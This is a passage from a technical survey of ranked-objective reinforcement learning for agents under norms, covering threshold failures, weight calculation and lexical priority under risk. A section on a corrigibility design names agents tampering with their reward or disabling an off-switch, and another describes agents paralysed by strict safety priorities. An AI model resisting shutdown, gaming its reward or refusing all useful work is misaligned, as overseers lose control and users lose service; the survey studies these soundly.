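Ding and colleagues trained each of four methods 20 times. They first used a constant learning rate, which makes the estimates keep fluctuating with recent random outcomes, and then a rate that fell to zero so that the estimates could settle.

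| Method | Best policy found, constant rate | Best policy found, falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a record of past rewards | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same, with a penalty of 1 for failure | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics about runs that miss the present state | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Choosing a whole policy before departure | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Removing the noise made the basic learner choose the same wrong policy every time. Noise and short-sighted decisions are therefore separate problems. The fourth method gives the clearest evidence of the damage from noise, since it makes no decisions along the way and still failed in 6 of 20 runs with a constant rate. In one of these runs, a run of lucky outcomes temporarily raised the estimated success rate of flying directly both ways above 88%, and the learner ranked that policy first, although its true success rate is 81%.

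None of the three repairs is a general solution. The failure penalty works because it makes a direct outward flight change the ship's expected record. When Ding and colleagues added a stop between the planets, the flight no longer changed that record, and the method found the best policy in none of 20 runs. The method with statistics also never found the best policy after they swapped the flight times of the two legs. Choosing a whole policy beforehand requires an estimate for every policy. Space Traders has nine policies, but the number grows exponentially with the number of states.

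### Where thresholds work and where they fail

Thresholds can select some policies that linear weights cannot. Suppose the delivery robot's routes earn 5 with no violations, 6 with one and 9 with two. A threshold of one violation selects the middle route, but no penalty weight does, because the middle route beats the first only at weights below 1 and the third only at weights above 3. Such routes lie in a concave part of the Pareto front.

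*Empirical evaluation methods for multiobjective reinforcement learning algorithms* (Vamplew and others, 2011), which Tercan and Prabhu cite, confirmed that thresholded Q-learning did much better than linear weights when the Pareto front was concave or most solutions lay in its concave parts. Linear weights did better when the agent received rewards along the way, because the thresholded learner didn't account for the rewards it had already received.

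Tercan and Prabhu classify objectives to predict such failures. An endpoint objective has rewards only in final states, while a path objective also has them earlier. A terminating objective gives the agent a reason to finish. The results so far come from individual test problems:

| Top objective | Second objective | Thresholded Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Terminating | Worked in the 2011 comparison |
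| Endpoint, not terminating | Various driving goals | Worked for Li and Czarnecki |
| Path | Any | Failed in the 2011 comparison |
| Endpoint and terminating | Not terminating | Failed in a maze built by Tercan and Prabhu |

For agents under norms, the failure with path objectives matters most, because a robot can usually violate a norm at any step, which makes a violation count a path objective. Li and Czarnecki's simulated car learned to yield, change lanes and cross intersections, and it then drove on a ring road without further training. But Tercan and Prabhu classify the car's top objective as an endpoint objective, so the result provides little evidence about norms that an agent can violate repeatedly.

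In the maze, the top objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a detour takes four and avoids it. If the goal is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9, the direct route is worth 90 from the start and the detour is worth 72.9.

Only the final step onto the goal meets a threshold of 100. Everywhere else, the agent takes the fastest route, so it ignores the bad tile. A threshold of 72.9 allows the detour, but it also allows the agent to wait beside the goal, since arriving one step later is still worth 90. Waiting avoids bad tiles just as well as arriving does, so the agent may never arrive.

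Slack fails in a similar way. Allowing the detour requires a slack of at least 90 − 72.9 = 17.1, but any slack of 10 or more lets the agent wait beside the goal. Tercan and Prabhu show that no slack works unless the discount factor is below about 0.62, far lower than the values researchers normally use.

A longer maze has four rows of bad tiles, with a penalty of 5 in the first and last rows and 4 in the middle rows. Avoiding each row takes two extra steps, so a sensible agent might avoid only the worse tiles. A single threshold can't produce this behaviour because values rise towards the goal, so a threshold low enough to permit the first detour also permits all the later ones. Slack can't produce it either. A two-step delay lowers the value more near the goal, so slack that permits the last detour also permits the earlier ones.

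Tercan and Prabhu tried to fix the learner by updating the top objective's values with the action the agent would actually take, given its second objective. This stopped the agent from waiting beside the goal but made the estimates unstable. Once waiting became acceptable, the updates were based on the agent waiting again, which lowered the estimate. When the estimate fell below the threshold, the updates were based on the agent moving on, which raised it again.

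### Protecting a threshold during policy updates

The main proposed remedy is a policy-gradient method. An objective's gradient is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters raises that objective fastest. But following the task's gradient may increase norm violations.

The method improves the most important objective until it reaches its threshold. It then moves to the next objective, but first bends that objective's gradient $g$ so that it no longer conflicts with the gradient $a$ of the objective above. The simplest way is to remove the conflicting part:

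$$g'=g-\frac{g\cdot a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a$$

If $g=(3,-2)$ and $a=(0,1)$, then $g'=(3,0)$, which is perpendicular to the norm's gradient. An infinitely small step in that direction leaves the norm value unchanged, but a real step can lower it if the norm value curves downwards. Tercan and Prabhu therefore rotate the direction further by a small angle $\Delta$. With $\Delta$ at 2 degrees, the new direction is about $(2.93, 0.10)$, which slows task progress slightly and raises the norm value slightly.

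Small enough steps of this kind provably improve the current objective without lowering those above it, until no sufficiently safe direction remains. The proof assumes that every objective is a smooth, concave function of the parameters, so none has separate peaks where the search could get stuck. The value of a neural-network policy generally doesn't meet this condition.

In a maze where avoiding bad tiles ranked first and speed second, 7 of 10 training runs with different random seeds produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. In a maze where reaching the goal ranked first and avoiding bad tiles second, 4 of 10 runs did. This is progress, because thresholded Q-learning cannot solve either type of problem. But 3 and 6 failed runs out of 10 in tiny mazes are too many for a method that is supposed to enforce norms.

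A third test used a tree with 32 fruits and six objectives. The new method found the right fruit when $\Delta$ was well chosen, while thresholded Q-learning and the version without extra bending failed. The results depended a good deal on $\Delta$, so the designer still has to tune it. Tercan and Prabhu expect more stable policy-gradient methods to reduce this sensitivity.

### Small errors in the estimates

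A neural network only approximates the true Q-values, and a threshold can turn a small error into a different action. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 expected violations and a shortcut actually causes 0.52. If the network estimates 0.49, the shortcut passes the filter, and the robot takes it even if the gain in task reward is tiny. If violations were instead penalized with a weight of 5, the same error would raise the shortcut's score by only 0.15, so it could change the robot's choice only if another action's score was higher by less than that.

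Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues tested how errors in value estimates affect an agent's choice among ten policies for a simulated submarine that searches for treasure. They added errors to the true values and counted how often the agent chose the wrong policy, over 1,000 random settings for each way of combining the objectives. When they raised every value by the same amount, the agent made no mistakes with linear weights, because the order of the scores stayed the same. With the thresholded order, it made many mistakes even when the errors were small, and almost every choice was wrong when they were large. In one example, the limit was 13 time steps and a policy took 14. An error of 2.5 made it appear to take 11.5, which moved it from eighth place to first.

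Errors that differed between policies also affected linear weights, but much less than they affected thresholds. The experiment involved no learning and tested only overestimates, so it doesn't show how large a trained network's errors would be. But it is strong evidence that the same errors do more harm to a thresholded order than to a weighted sum.

Clipping also introduces errors. Suppose an action ends the run and causes a violation half the time, with a threshold of −0.5. Its true value is −0.5, which is acceptable. But clipping each sample gives −0.5 after a clean run and −1 after a violation, so the average is −0.75 and the action seems unacceptable. Li and Czarnecki also calculate how accurate the network has to be. If it underestimates the value of a safe state by more than $(1-1/\gamma)h$, a safe action appears to miss the threshold. With a threshold $h$ of −0.5, this margin is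 about 0.056 for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and only 0.005 for 0.99. Their solution is to learn unclipped values and accept actions whose estimates are within a set slack of the best one, so that an error common to all actions cancels out.

An agent that learns accurate averages can still choose the wrong action. For example, a threshold might allow one violation per run. An action that causes no violations in half of its runs and two in the other half meets this threshold on average, but half of its runs break the limit. Vamplew and colleagues call this problem value function interference and show that it can arise even when the environment has no randomness. In their example, the utility of a result is twice its first number minus the product of the other two. Two later actions give the results (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), which both have a utility of 9. An agent that chooses between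 them at random learns their average, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5. It therefore prefers another route with a utility of 7.

Always breaking ties the same way cut the share of training runs that ended with the wrong route by almost 30 percentage points. Some settings still failed in every run, apparently because the agent's highest-valued action kept changing during training. This action changes very often in deep Q-networks, so they may be especially prone to this problem.

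### Newer remedies

Vamplew and colleagues suggest learning the whole distribution of results instead of the average. If an agent knows that an action causes no violations half the time and two the other half, it can apply a per-run threshold correctly. Cai and others (2023) propose rewarding each step by how much it changes the utility of everything the agent has received so far. If utility falls by 10 for each violation after the first, the agent loses 10 when it commits its second. An ordinary learner can use this reward, but the designer loses the separate values that help to explain the agent's decisions.

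*LPPG-RL* (2025) continues the work on gradients. It criticises the methods of Tercan and Prabhu and of Skalse and colleagues because their thresholds depend on the scale of the reward, so designers need prior knowledge and repeated tuning to set them. Its method treats the ranking of objectives as a series of projections and balances progress on them automatically. This would remove the need for that tuning, but a designer who wants a limit of one violation per 1,000 deliveries still has to specify it.

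For single decisions with no later consequences, *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) proves upper limits on how much reward a learner that ranks its objectives loses while its estimates are still uncertain. In the simplest case, these limits grow with the square root of the number of objectives, while the limit for a learner that adds the objectives together grows in proportion to their number. Adding minor norms at the bottom of the ranking therefore raises the limit for the top norm, though less than under a weighted sum. The proof doesn't cover sequences of decisions, where past violations matter.

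A designer can also do without thresholds. The ranked agents in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* compare their norm values exactly, and Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a strict ranking always has an optimal policy that needs no memory. A strict ranking removes the dependence on past violations, but exact comparisons remain sensitive to errors, so an agent that estimates its norm values with a neural network would still need a small tolerance.

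## Priorities among conflicting norms

Suppose the delivery robot is carrying medicine that a patient needs by noon. The road is closed, so the robot must cross the lawn to arrive in time. One norm requires delivery by noon and another forbids driving on the lawn. Ranking both norms above the task reward doesn't determine which one the robot should break, so the designer also needs a way to set priorities between norms.

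### Embedding several ranked values

Ethical embedding originally handled one moral value alongside the task. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extend it to a value system, which is a set of moral values in a total order, so one of any two values always ranks above the other. Each value has its own reward, positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones. The value system also includes the agent's task as the value of achievement, which may never rank first because the researchers hold that the end doesn't justify the means.

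The desired policy is the best one under the lexicographic order. In any finite environment, some set of positive weights makes this policy optimal. The proof adds one value at a time. It combines all the values below the top one into a single reward, using weights that respect their order, and then applies the two-objective result to this reward and the top value.

The theorem is right, but the proof skips a step. Suppose injuries rank above trespasses, which rank above the task:

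| Policy | Injuries | Trespasses | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 5 |

If we ignore injuries, policy A is best on both trespasses and the task, so even a trespass weight of 0.1 puts it first. A huge penalty for injuries rules out A, and at that trespass weight policy C scores 4.8 and B scores −0.1. But B is first under the ranking, and it outscores C only if the trespass weight is above 5. The designer therefore has to choose the weights for lower-ranked values by comparing the policies that are already best on the higher-ranked ones. This is always possible in a finite environment.

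The algorithm computes the part of the convex hull that belongs to positive weights, sorts its policies lexicographically and takes the first, $\pi^*$. A linear program then looks for weights $\mathbf w$ that make $\pi^*$ the only winner from the starting state $s_0$:

$$\min_{\mathbf w}\ \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf V^{\pi^*}(s_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf V^{\pi^*}(s_0)\ge\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf V^{\pi}(s_0)+\epsilon\ \text{ for every other }\pi$$

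All weights must be positive, the task has a weight of 1, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that should avoid pedestrians (safety), avoid bumpy ground (comfort) and reach its destination (achievement), in that order of priority. The hull contained 14 policies. The desired policy earned 6 on achievement with no penalties, while the policy that maximized achievement alone earned 10 but incurred penalties of 20 and 7.5 on the other two values. With the calculated weights, an ordinary Q-learner learned the desired policy.

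The weights were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, so the most important value had the smallest weight. These numbers are largely arbitrary, because the desired policy incurs no safety or comfort penalties. Its weighted value is 6 whatever the safety and comfort weights are, so the program has nothing to minimise and may return any weights that meet the constraints. Safety and comfort also do not conflict in this test, since one policy fully satisfies both. Swapping their ranks would therefore not change the desired policy, whereas the order did matter in the 2026 paper by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues.

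They also measured computing time in a synthetic grid with one dimension per value. With seven squares per dimension, computing the hull took about 6 seconds for four values and 4.8 hours for seven. Sorting the policies and solving the linear program each took a few thousandths of a second. The grid grew from 2,401 to 823,543 states, which explains part of the increase, but the time per state also rose about ninefold.

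### Ordered restraining bolts

The ordered restraining bolts of Neufeld and colleagues treat each norm as a separate objective. With $Q_i$ as the best attainable Q-values for norm $i$ alone, their condition for ruling out dilemmas is

$$\bigcap_{i}\ \arg\max_{a}\,Q_i(s,a)\neq\emptyset\quad\text{for every state }s$$

When this condition fails, the designer supplies a total order of the norms. The goal is then a prioritised compliance policy, which lexicographically minimises the norms' discounted violation counts from every state. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists. The definition covers only the norms, but the task reward still breaks ties between policies that are equal on all of them, because it has a weight of 1 in the final sum.

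They find the penalties $r_i$ with a modified linear program:

$$\min\ \sum_i r_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf w\cdot\mathbf V^{\pi^*}(s)\ge\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf V^{\pi}(s)+\epsilon,\quad r_i>0,\quad \mathbf w=(r_1,\dots,r_N,1)$$

Minimising the sum of the penalties avoids the problem in the car example, because the sum changes even when the best policy violates no norms. Their main theorem states that, with the resulting penalties, every policy that is optimal for the combined reward respects the order of the norms.

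In the main case study, a merchant gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market on the other side of a map, where bandits attack anyone who enters a dangerous area. The highest-priority norm requires the merchant to reach the market before sunset after leaving home. The next forbids entering dangerous areas, but the way to the market leads through one. With only the norm against entering dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and reached the market before sunset. It avoided a second dangerous area, although crossing it would have brought more resources.

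The calculated penalty was 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area.

### Why a higher-ranked norm can have a smaller weight

A simplified version of the merchant's choice, with invented rewards, shows how this happens:

| Route | Missed deadlines | Dangerous areas | Task reward | Score with weights 17 and 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 0 | −17 |
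| To market through one dangerous area | 0 | 1 | 40 | −16 |
| To market through two dangerous areas | 0 | 2 | 95 | −17 |

The ranking selects the route through one dangerous area. Let $r_1$ be the weight on missed deadlines and $r_2$ the weight on danger. This route scores higher than the route through two areas only if $40-r_2>95-2r_2$, so $r_2$ must be above 55. It scores higher than staying at home only if $40-r_2>-r_1$, so $r_1$ must be above $r_2-40$, which is just over 15 when $r_2$ is just over 55.

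The deadline needs a smaller weight because the task reward already gives the merchant a reason to go to market. The norm against dangerous areas has to overcome the task reward, which favours entering the second dangerous area. A weight therefore measures how much extra incentive a norm needs on a particular map, not how important the norm is. The norm against dangerous areas had a weight of 57.5 in the first case study but only 2.9 in another on the same kind of map, where a contrary-to-duty norm required the merchant to hand over its goods if attacked. The merchant presumably had much less to gain from entering under that norm.

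These weights can produce the wrong priority if the environment changes. If prices fall and both trips to market earn 30 less, the route through one dangerous area scores −46 and staying at home still scores −17. The merchant would then stay at home and violate its top norm.

A lower-ranked norm's weight can also be too large. With a single norm, any weight above the minimum works, but if the designer raises $r_2$ to 100 and leaves $r_1$ at 17, the merchant stays at home. The designer can safely raise the top norm's weight on its own, but adding a safety margin to a lower norm requires raising the weights above it as well.

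Calculating the merchant's two weights took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory. Each added norm makes the hull harder to compute, because the norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. To reduce computation, the linear program can include only the constraints for the agent's possible starting states, so the merchant's weights may fail if the merchant strays from its best policy.

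### Suspending and restoring norms

Computing the hull takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't have to be repeated when the order of the values changes. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues point out that the hull already contains the best policy for every possible order, so a new order only requires sorting the policies again and solving another linear program.

Neufeld and colleagues also let the designer suspend individual norms. The agent has separate Q-values for the task, $Q_0$, and for each norm, $Q_i$, and in state $s$ at time $t$ it chooses the action with the highest value of

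$$Q_0(s,a)+\sum_i r_i\,f_i(t)\,Q_i(s,a)$$

Here $f_i(t)$ is 1 while norm $i$ is in force and 0 while it is suspended. A change may require new weights, but these come from the stored hull. An entirely new norm, however, adds an objective and an automaton that the hull does not cover.

In a test, the merchant is forbidden to cut wood, with a penalty weight of 88.1. After 15 steps, a permission to cut wood when carrying none takes effect, and its weight of −88.1 cancels the penalty. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at the second and then left the trees alone again.

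This test was easy because using the permission takes only one action. The stored Q-values are estimates for an agent that takes one action and then follows the policy it learned earlier. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to stay off a lawn that takes five steps to cross, and the owner then lifts the prohibition. The Q-value for driving onto the grass is still based on the robot following the old prohibition afterwards, which may mean turning back. The robot could therefore keep to the road until it is retrained.

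### Who chooses the order

These algorithms enforce a priority order that has to be supplied to them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues take a society's shared value system as input, but people in the same society often disagree about priorities. The robot's patient would probably put the medicine first, but the owner of the lawn might not.

Researchers in pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems serve people with different values, would let the priorities vary. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a pluralistic agent as one that has several objectives, lets users adjust the trade-offs between them, and considers diverse user preferences. *Adaptive Alignment* (2024) goes further and calls for systems that adapt on their own to individual users, use cases and contexts.

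Adjustable priorities suit objectives that mainly affect the user, such as the length of a chatbot's answers, but are a poor fit for norms that protect other people. If the robot's customers could set its priorities, each would have a reason to rank protecting the neighbour's lawn below delivering on time. Somebody who answers to both the customers and the neighbours, such as a city council, would have to decide which priorities customers may change.

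### What a total order cannot express

Even a legitimate authority may not want to rank every pair of norms. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues mention that ethicists treat four principles of bioethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) as equally important at first sight, though people often rank them for a particular application. A strict total order cannot represent equal norms. The designer can combine two equal norms into one objective by adding up their violations, but then one violation of either norm counts exactly as much as one violation of the other, which may not be what "equally important" means.

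Norms can also be incomparable, so that neither of two options is better but they aren't equal either. If two options are exactly equal, a slight improvement to one makes it better. But a person who can't say whether arriving late with medicine is worse than damaging a garden usually still can't say after learning that the delay would be a minute shorter.

Priorities also depend on context. Crossing a lawn seems right when delivering urgent medicine but wrong when delivering a pair of shoes, so no single ranking of "deliver on time" and "stay off the grass" works for both. The designer can split the delivery norm in two, ranking urgent medicine deliveries above staying off the grass and ordinary deliveries below it. Restraining bolts can express this split because each norm has a condition that triggers it. But every split adds an objective and an automaton, so splitting norms by context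 makes the hull much harder to compute.

### Planning with a partial order

A partial order can leave some pairs unranked. Neufeld and colleagues say in a footnote that their framework can support some partial orders, but they don't show how. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) presents a planning method for such preferences. The method represents the user's preferences between outcomes as an automaton and uses it to construct a multi-objective MDP. It compares policies using the weak stochastic order, under which a policy is undominated exactly when it is Pareto-optimal in that MDP.

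The weak stochastic order works as follows. For each outcome, it considers the probability of reaching that outcome or a better one. One policy is at least as good as another if this probability is at least as high for every outcome. Suppose the robot can deliver on time or late, with or without crossing the lawn. On time without crossing is best, late with crossing is worst, and the two mixed outcomes are incomparable:

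| Policy | Best outcome | On time, or better | Lawn intact, or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross, arrive on time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always go round, arrive late | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half best outcome, half worst | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% best outcome, 60% worst | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The third policy dominates the fourth, but no policy dominates any of the first three. A follow-up paper, *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2024), uses three stochastic orders to compare policies and demonstrates the procedure with a robot in a grid world.

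These methods avoid inventing a priority that nobody holds, but they can leave several policies for the robot to choose from. If the robot chooses by task reward, it will cross the lawn whenever crossing yields more reward, so the reward will determine how to resolve a conflict between norms that the people who wrote them left open. The designer could instead have the robot ask a person, if there is time.

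### Ranked safety objectives for corrigible agents

Another response to disagreement is to rank only a few norms that most people could accept. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for corrigibility, an agent's openness to correction and shutdown. Nayebi argues that a small set is preferable because aligning an agent with too many objectives runs into computational limits.

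In the basic model, the agent can act at once, wait for a human to approve the action, or shut itself off. If it waits, the human can allow the action or turn the agent off. The agent has five objectives:

| Rank | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defer to the human | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or shutting itself off |
| 2 | Keep the off-switch usable | Minus the change in the estimated chance that the switch works |
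| 3 | Tell the truth | 1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Limit side effects | Minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply is intact |
| 5 | Do the task | Between $-B$ and $B$ |

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with weights $\alpha_1>\alpha_2>\alpha_3>\alpha_4>\alpha_5>0$ and minimum gaps between them:

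$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

The number $|c_{\min}|$, at most 1, is the smallest side-effect penalty that the agent must still take into account. With $B=1$ and $|c_{\min}|=0.1$, for example, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. The approach is therefore closer to ethical embedding than to a strict ranking. Nayebi raises the same objection to finite penalties as Alcaraz does, in slides for a 2026 talk. The five-objective design addresses this objection by limiting the task reward to $B$.

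Nayebi also proves that no single reward can satisfy all the criteria for corrigibility across a class of environments where the agent can tamper with its reward and catastrophes earn positive reward. The weighted sum is itself a single number, so having several objectives can't explain how the design avoids this result. The design seems to succeed because it rewards deference directly and because designers would hard-wire the objectives.

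Under the one-round theorem, every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off-switch usable, tells the truth and incurs no side-effect penalty, however the human behaves. All four safety objectives reach their maximum scores together, so they never conflict in this model. Each one only has to outweigh the task, and their order makes no difference. The order would matter if, say, the agent had to lie to keep the off-switch working, but the theorem doesn't cover such a case.

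The guarantee weakens gradually when the agent learns its objectives imperfectly. The probability of a failure in one round is at most

$$\left(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right)$$

where the $\Delta$s measure how far the weights exceed the required gaps, $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the planning error and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the error in the learned objectives. For the example weights, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so a combined error of 0.01 allows a failure probability of about 11%. Larger gaps lower this limit, but they also magnify errors in the learned safety scores.

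The extension to many rounds is much more restricted than it looks. It requires every margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$. The third margin, $|c_{\min}|\alpha_4-2B\alpha_5$, is always below $\alpha_4$, while the conditions on the weights make $B_{\max}$ larger than $4.5\alpha_4$. Both can hold only if

$$\alpha_4>9\alpha_4\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\gamma<0.1$$

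An agent with such a discount factor values a reward two steps away at less than 1% of an immediate one, so the theorem doesn't apply to agents that plan ahead. Nayebi suggests enlarging the gaps automatically as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but larger weights don't help under this condition because $B_{\max}$ grows with them.

Nayebi names other limits. The proposed measures of honesty and side effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) but would need richer data for agents that use tools for hours. Robots and programs that write code have too many possible actions for the current side-effect measure. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever misbehave, though an auditor can check a limited number of steps efficiently. The design also counts every action without approval as a failure, so a human would have to approve each step of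 a long task. The 2026 workshop version changed the opening claim from the first "implementable framework" for corrigibility to the first complete formal solution in the off-switch game. The new claim is closer to what the one-round theorem supports.

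## Strict priority when every action carries some risk

Every useful action may carry some chance of violating the highest-ranked norm. In that case, two actions rarely have exactly the same expected number of violations. Under a strict ranking, lower objectives only break ties, so they almost never affect what the agent does.

### The car that stays in the garage

Neufeld and colleagues compare two policies for a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. One takes the user to the destination, and the other ignores the user and stays in the garage. If a parked car has no chance of a collision, the strict ranking selects staying in the garage, however small the risk on the road. A lower-ranked norm would not change this, so the car would stay parked even if its second norm were to take injured people to hospital.

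The delivery robot has the same problem if the long route is not perfectly safe. Suppose the robot skids off the road into somebody's garden once in every 1,000 deliveries on the long route. That route then has 0.001 expected violations per delivery.

| Policy | Expected violations | Task reward | Score at weight 4 | Score at weight 100 | Score at weight 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
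| Long route | 0.001 | 5 | 4.996 | 4.9 | −1 |
| Cross the lawn | 1 | 9 | 5 | −91 | −5,991 |

The strict ranking now picks the depot. A penalty weight agrees with it only if the long route scores below zero:

$$5-0.001\,w<0\iff w>5{,}000$$

The long route beats the lawn if $5-0.001w>9-w$, which means $w$ is above about 4.004. The robot therefore takes the road for any weight between 4.004 and 5,000. A designer could misjudge the weight by a factor of several hundred and the robot would still deliver the parcels without going on the lawn.

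Ethical embedding doesn't help here, because it is meant to reproduce the strict ranking. The norm-optimal policy is now to stay at the depot, so the algorithm would return a weight just above 5,000, and the robot would never deliver anything even though the guarantee holds.

Strict priority doesn't always make an agent stand still. If waiting at the depot blocked the pavement once every 500 days and driving were safer, the robot would drive. A duty to bring something about can keep an agent acting forever. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers the view that great art is worth more than any number of small improvements to people's lives. On that view, all charitable money would go to art, since almost anyone has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece with enough support. Similarly, a robot with a top-ranked duty to rescue people from a river would patrol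 the bank and never deliver a parcel.

When the risks are close, a strict ranking also makes the agent's choice depend on differences it can hardly measure. Suppose a robot must choose between two roads with 0.001 and 0.0011 expected violations per trip. It would need to drive each road about 840,000 times before the measured difference was likely to be twice its standard error. With fewer trips, which road looks safer depends largely on chance, and the robot may take that road even if the other gives far more reward.

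### Three ways to treat a small chance

Philosophers have argued about this problem for decades. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) traces it to Robert Nozick's 1974 discussion of rights. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised it against theories that absolutely prohibit some kinds of action. In its example, a skier is endangering several people's lives, and the only way to save them is to kill the skier. Jackson and Smith ask what a bystander should do if it is absolutely wrong to kill someone who poses a threat unintentionally, but the bystander isn't sure whether the skier is endangering people intentionally.

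Huemer extends the argument to every theory on which some reason outweighs any quantity of a lesser good. Suppose an action would do a lot of good but has a probability $p$ of violating the higher reason. He considers three answers:

1. The action is wrong whenever $p$ is above zero. Almost any action might break a promise that the agent has forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would make every action wrong.
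2. The action is wrong only when $p$ is 1. Since almost nothing is certain, the prohibition would hardly ever apply.
3. The action is wrong when $p$ is above some threshold $t$. Below it, enough good can justify the risk.

A strict ranking of expected counts is close to the first answer, but it always permits at least one action, because some option has the lowest count. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of a doctor who can treat a fatal disease with one of three drugs, which have a 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 probability of killing the patient. If death has infinite disutility, all three drugs score minus infinity, and the theory can't rank them. A strict ranking that minimises expected deaths correctly selects the third drug. But if the disease were only a mild rash, the same ranking would leave the patient untreated.

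### Small risks that add up

Most defenders of absolute prohibitions who want to permit ordinary risks need something like the third answer. Huemer's main objection is that a threshold can permit each of two actions separately but forbid the pair. With a threshold of 1%, the robot may make a delivery that has a 0.6% chance of a violation, and it may make a second, independent delivery with the same risk. But together the two deliveries have about a 1.2% chance of at least one violation, which exceeds the threshold.

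Two permissible actions can be wrong together when one changes what the other will do. If cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, it is fine to cut one but not both. But the robot's deliveries don't affect each other, so it is hard to see why doing both should be wrong if each is right whether or not the robot does the other.

The problem is much worse with many actions. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and courts may convict only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. After a million convictions at that level of risk, the courts would have punished about ten innocent people on average, and the chance that they had punished none would be about 1 in 22,000. If the threshold applies to the whole series of convictions, it forbids almost any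 criminal justice system for a large society.

Huemer objects that if earlier risks use up the allowance for later ones, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. A new jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt, but jurors who had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need to be 99% sure. Likewise, a robot with a yearly allowance would refuse a delivery in December that it would have made in January. If the allowance covers all the companies in a city, one company's deliveries could stop another's robots from delivering.

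Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the threshold by basing the prohibition on what each individual can object to. A million trials put no single innocent person at much risk, so none has a strong enough complaint. Huemer tests a view of this kind with a war that a soldier can end in several ways. A 10% threshold forbids shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, but it permits choosing one of ten cities at random and destroying it, with a million civilians inside, because each resident faces only a 10% risk. The robot could use the same loophole by crossing one of 1,000 lawns at random on each trip. Each owner would face a 0.1% risk, but the robot would commit a violation every time. Limits on each person's risk are a reasonable addition to a limit on total harm, but they can't replace it.

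Another reply is to ignore risks that are small enough. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that absolutist theories can give enough guidance if we disregard very small chances of violating a duty. Martin Smith credits Lee-Stronach with combining this idea with ranked utilities, but warns that it can destabilise decision theory. He proposes defining negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable it is. This requires a judgement about what is normal, which probabilities alone don't provide. Lazar, in *In dubious battle*, considers a threshold modelled on proof beyond reasonable doubt for decisions about killing, but finds the objections to it insurmountable.

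Stefánsson (2024) argues in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that ranked utilities permit choice cycles, lead to paralysis, or give extreme importance to the smallest possible difference in value. A cycle can arise, for example, if a robot treats risks within 1 percentage point of each other as equal. Suppose three routes have risks of 0, 0.6% and 1.2%, and the riskier ones earn more. The robot prefers the second route to the first and the third to the second, because it treats the risks in each pair as equal and chooses the route that earns more. But it also prefers the first to the third, because their risks differ by more than 1 percentage point.

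The filter in lexicographic Q-learning avoids the cycle by comparing every route with the safest one. It keeps the first two routes, and the robot takes the second. But if the first route closes, the safest remaining route has a risk of 0.6%, so the third route passes the filter and the robot takes it. The robot therefore accepts twice the risk because it lost a route it wasn't going to use. An absolute threshold of 1% avoids both this problem and the cycle, although small risks can still add up.

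### Limiting what the task can be worth

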